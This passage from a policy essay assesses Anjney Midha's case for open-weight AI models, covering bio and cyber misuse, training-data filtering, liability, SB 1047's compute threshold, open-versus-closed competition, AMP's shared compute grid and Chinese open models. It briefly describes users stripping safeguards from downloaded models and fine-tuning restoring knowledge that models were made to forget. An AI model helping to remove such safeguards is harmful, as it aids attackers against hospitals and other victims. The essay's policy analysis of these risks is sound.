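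Midha barely addresses this question in his 2024 reply. He dismissed the danger of a model going rogue by itself, like Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*. A person who asks a model for help doing harm is a more ordinary threat, and Midha wanted governments to concentrate on such malicious users. But the police may not find them in time to prevent the harm.

There is less evidence that models add much to the threat of biological attacks than to the threat of hacking. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and experts who scored the plans found no significant difference. Those chatbots are now very old, and the study tested only planning, while making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. More recently, CAISI found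 that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. That shows how often the model answers such questions, not how much its answers would help an attacker.

In biology, keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a promising safeguard that survives a download. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Che and colleagues had needed far fewer steps to restore knowledge that finished models had been made to forget.

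A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. These models were also small, and a much larger one might deduce some of what its developer left out. Filtering would probably do less against hacking, because writing and repairing code takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. For biology, though, companies like Mistral could use filtering to reduce the risk and still publish their weights.

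### Who pays when nobody can find the attacker

Midha's car comparison is fair up to a point. If someone retrains Mistral 7B to write scam letters, it would be harsh to make Mistral compensate every victim. But carmakers do not have the "zero liability" he wanted for model developers. Courts hold them responsible for defective designs, and governments set safety standards for new cars and can order recalls. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model can also offer copies to everybody, which a driver who modifies a car cannot do.

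The comparison also depends on being able to find the driver. Cars have number plates, and most countries require drivers to carry insurance. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates hit-and-run victims even when nobody can trace the driver. If an untraceable attacker shuts down the hospital's computers, then under Midha's rule the hospital, its insurer and its patients bear the loss.

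Unlimited liability would be a bad answer too. Mistral could not predict what strangers might do with its models, so it could hardly insure against the harm, and would probably stop publishing weights. Z.ai, in China, might ignore an American judgment. Ordinary negligence law is a sensible compromise, and the final version of SB 1047 came close to it. Under negligence law, a developer that tested its model properly and took reasonable precautions would owe nothing for a stranger's crime. A fund like the British one could cover victims whom negligence law leaves out, although someone would have to decide which developers pay into it.

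Sites that distribute models could also do more. Hugging Face forbids models designed for breaking into systems, and in October it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still on the site in November. Removing them would not stop a determined criminal, who could strip the safeguards without help, but it would make misuse somewhat harder for everyone else.

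### Anthropic's position and the open letter

Amodei's statement is more favourable to open weights than Anthropic's critics suggest. One of his reasons for opposing a ban on Chinese open models is that it would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asks for three other things:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
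- action against industrial-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one
- mandatory safety tests before release

He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He agrees with the open letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests to settle such questions.

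Masnick is scathing about the complaint over distillation, which he considers a form of learning. He argues that companies that trained their own models on other people's writing, including pirated books in Anthropic's case, are badly placed to call it theft. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, and limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's sales, but that is not an argument against safety tests.

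Tests could still hurt open developers more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters to the service and try again. An open developer can't rely on filters, because users can remove them, so it may have to keep the weights private unless a method such as filtering the training data works. For the most capable models, mandatory testing might then amount to the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want. That would be reasonable if it kept a pandemic weapon out of circulation, but harder to justify if it only prevented a modest increase in phishing. A testing law would therefore need to specify how much added harm is unacceptable.

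The letter AMP signed refers to "real and distinct risks", which is more careful than Midha's phrase from 2024, "largely science fiction". *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2026, notes that AI developers and government institutes go further and now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help as a credible concern.

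The contrast with 2024 is smaller than it looks, because Midha always accepted that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks, and the letter's signatories discuss only those attacks and never mention biology.

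## Do open weights spread power and help smaller companies?

Midha also argues that open weights are fairer, because a small company can build on a strong model without raising the money to train one, and a few rich companies can't keep the technology to themselves. Open weights do help small companies in this way. But they spread power less than he suggests, because a few companies still own most of the computing power and decide which models to release.

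### What a small company gains

Suppose a five-person start-up sells record-summarising software to hospitals. It can't afford to train a model, so it downloads Mistral 7B, which Mistral has already paid to train, fine-tunes it on sample records and runs it on rented chips or on each hospital's own machines. In June 2024 Midha said that when Mistral or Facebook releases weights, start-ups can "pick up on their investments and build on top of them".

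The five founders also have more choice of supplier. If the firm that rents them chips raises its prices, they can move the same model elsewhere. If somebody releases a better model, they can switch to it, although they would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing. With a closed model, they would have to send patients' records to the developer and depend on its prices and its decisions about when to retire a version.

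According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026, the first such increase by an open developer. Its customers could pay more, change models, or look for another company to run the same weights. Customers of a closed developer would have had only the first two options.

### The "regressive tax"

Legal costs can work like a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. If complying with a law cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a start-up with $20 million would spend a tenth of its money on compliance in the first year, while Google would hardly notice the expense. Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" and added that large companies would use their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to shape its definitions.

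He is right about fixed costs in general, but the five founders would have had no obligations under this bill, because it covered only very expensive models. And if the bill had handicapped their rivals, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have welcomed it, but they opposed it.

The bill could still have hurt the founders indirectly, because they would have had no model to adapt if fear of liability had stopped Meta or Mistral from releasing weights. This is the better argument, and it depends on how much liability the law imposes, not on who can afford lawyers.

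### The 10^26 threshold

Midha predicted that better algorithms would soon let developers match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using far less computing. He concluded that SB 1047's threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". The prediction was right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that takes less computing to train falls below the threshold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many AI tests on one scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate:

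*operations needed after n years = 10^26 ÷ 6^n*

If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years (10^26 ÷ 36). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. Even at the low end, a developer would need only a quarter of the original computing after two years. A law with a fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

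Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same on Epoch's general index and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. SB 1047's computing threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. Better algorithms alone can't explain an 86-fold reduction in six months.

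More companies would cross the threshold only if their training runs grew. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A start-up whose runs grew at that pace from 10^24 operations would reach 10^26 in just under three years.

Even then, the bill's second test, that the computing must cost more than $100 million, would probably have protected the start-up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today, a run of that size would cost about $47 million by the time the start-up reached it.

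Midha said the dollar test had "the same fundamental flaws" and asked whether salaries, datasets and earlier training runs would count towards it. The version in print that week counted only computing power, so it excluded salaries and datasets but left open whether earlier training runs would count.

His interviewer also suggested that the bill would have treated Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer from 1999, as a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example". The interviewer had confused operations per second with the total number of operations used to train a model. A G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold.

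Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 strengthens the part that Midha got right. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

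Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, and a low enough threshold would reach small companies, which comes closest to what Midha feared. But regulators can also add a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53 keeps the 10^26 figure and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. However, this lets a small company with a dangerous model escape those duties.

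### How open models compare on ability, price and use

The founders gain little from a free model if their rivals can rent a much better one. In June 2025 Midha said that open models were about six months or less behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimates mostly bear him out:

| What Epoch AI measured | Published | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
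| Understanding furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures come from an index that combines many tests. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The other two results, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that the gap is larger in particular skills than on the general index.

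On 1 September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which reports these figures, says the gap resets with every round of releases, and closed developers have released stronger models since. A company that wants to run a model on its own equipment has to accept a weaker one. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points behind the best closed model, and the best for a single graphics chip was 23 behind.

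Mozilla's 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A likely reason, which Midha suggested on the *Sovereign AI* episode of The Cognitive Revolution, is that large organisations buy insurance along with technology because they want somebody to take responsibility when a system fails. Closed developers often provide this insurance as standard, while a small company selling an adapted open model has to provide it itself.

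Open models do especially well on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights. These figures probably overstate how widely open models are used, because OpenRouter suits developers who like to switch models and compare prices, and the figures exclude anyone who goes directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Midha has an interest in OpenRouter too. He wrote a16z's post about its investment in the service, and the investor directory f4.fund lists AMP among the later backers.

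None of these figures shows how revenue divides between open and closed models. Open models' share of revenue is probably smaller than their share of use, because they cost less and people can run them without paying the developer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August and says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought in this money. If customers start to switch to these models, Anthropic may have to cut its prices, which would help even small companies that don't use open models.

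### Whittaker's objection and AMP's answer

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, doubts that open models do much to reduce the power of large technology companies. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, she and two co-authors accepted that people can inspect and reuse open models, but argued that a few companies still control the computing power, the data, the main software tools and access to customers. They also argued that those companies benefit when outsiders improve a released model for free.

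Our five founders get their model for free, but they may have to rent chips from Amazon or Google and sell to hospitals that already buy software from Microsoft. Developers in Mozilla's survey named the cost of computing and infrastructure more often than any other obstacle (27%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Midha largely agrees about computing power. "The world's wealthiest and most powerful companies are hoarding the infrastructure for themselves," he says in The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). AMP is his attempt to address this.

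AMP buys computing capacity from data centre companies and shares it among AI labs. Midha compares this to the early electricity grids in *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a Latent Space podcast interview. A steel factory that needed extra power at night and a shoe mill that needed it by day could share generators, instead of each owning one that stood idle half the time. AMP guarantees each lab a minimum amount of capacity and lets it draw more for short periods.

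Sharing computing power addresses a real problem for small labs. They have to sign large, long-term contracts for capacity they often don't use, according to Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute*. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* reports AMP's estimate that 30% to 40% of the computing power inside independent labs sits idle. If ten labs each rent 1,000 chips and leave 350 idle, sharing could free up to 3,500 chips, provided the labs don't all want them at once. Labs that buy together can also bargain for better prices.

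The grid is still small. AMP promises 200 megawatts by the end of 2026 and aims for 1.9 gigawatts over five years (*Key Facts and Figures*, 2026). Midha told Latent Space that even 1.2 gigawatts, which AMP had not fully secured, was "nothing". He had expected spare capacity by the end of the year, but said "it's all gone".

Midha calls AMP an independent operator, like PJM, which runs the electricity grid in part of the eastern United States. But PJM does not own shares in its customers, whereas AMP has an investment arm. Sources reports that AMP gives its portfolio companies computing at cost and resells any excess at "a modest profit". Midha has sat on the boards of Mistral and Black Forest Labs, both founding members of the grid. When capacity is short, AMP has a financial reason to serve companies like these before a start-up it has no stake in.

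Not all of AMP's investments favour small companies, either. Midha says AMP put a few hundred million dollars into Anthropic in 2026. The Star names Anthropic among the few companies that can already get all the computing they need. AMP has also set aside a couple of thousand Nvidia chips for non-profit users such as university labs, which is a more direct way to spread access.

### Countries that want their own AI

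Midha makes a similar case for countries. He told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2025 that governments want control over the AI their citizens and industries will depend on, partly for legal reasons. American law, including the Cloud Act, applies to American cloud companies wherever their customers are, and he asked whether foreign customers would accept the US government having "total access" to their work. That overstates the Act, which lets American authorities demand data held abroad through legal process such as a warrant. But a French hospital may still want to avoid exposing its data to such demands, and it can do so by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

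His other reason is cultural. Midha, a native Hindi speaker, said ChatGPT speaks the language "like an American tourist visiting India". He advised countries to turn their own texts into training data, find a partner that releases its model's weights, and have local companies train that model further.

Labenz, the podcast's host, thought most countries would be better off giving their data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He expected that, for at least two to five years, a Brazilian national champion would serve Brazilians worse than those companies would. Midha agreed that most countries shouldn't train models from scratch yet, but thought local companies would be better at adapting a model to local hospitals and banks. Labenz acknowledged that a country could do both.

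Some communities are already building their own models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything. An institute in Abu Dhabi published six models with their data and code in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

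However, Whittaker's objection also applies to countries, because Midha wants them to control their models while relying on the United States for chips. A government that followed his advice could run its model without OpenAI's permission, but would need the US government's permission to buy more chips.

### "China's game"

In October 2025, Midha told a conference in Riyadh that open-source AI was "really China's game right now", apart from Mistral and some small, specialised American models. Nolan (2025) reports in *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'* that Midha found this discouraging. Midha was broadly right. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released that August, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, against 146 for Alibaba's best open model, though the margins of error overlap. Counting closed models as well, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been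 American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

Midha also forecast "a wave of open-weight models from American labs" within three to five months, or between late January and late March 2026. The start-up Arcee released Trinity Large in January, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super in March. Google's Gemma 4 followed on 2 April, about a week late. More came later in the year, including Amazon's Ergo, which Lambert (2026) discusses in *Podcast #21*. The forecast was fairly good on timing, although the number of releases was modest for a wave.

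Midha credited the coming releases to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which he said would free researchers from worrying about fifty sets of state laws. That claim is harder to accept, since California and New York passed AI laws anyway. The American releases also didn't end China's lead. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten in August 2026 were Chinese.

Depending on a few Chinese or corporate developers also concentrates power, though less than depending on a closed service does. Nobody can take back the model the five founders have downloaded, but the founders can't make its developer release the next one. Midha praised Facebook in 2024 for releasing weights, but its parent company, Meta, kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Midha expects China to keep releasing its best models only while it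 sees them as a source of soft power.

If those releases stopped, the founders' model would keep working but fall further behind each month. They could switch to models from Mistral, Google or Amazon, so each additional developer that releases strong models reduces that risk. But they still have no say over the most capable models, which their developers keep closed. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, and he writes that it is "irrelevant" whether that government also publishes weights.
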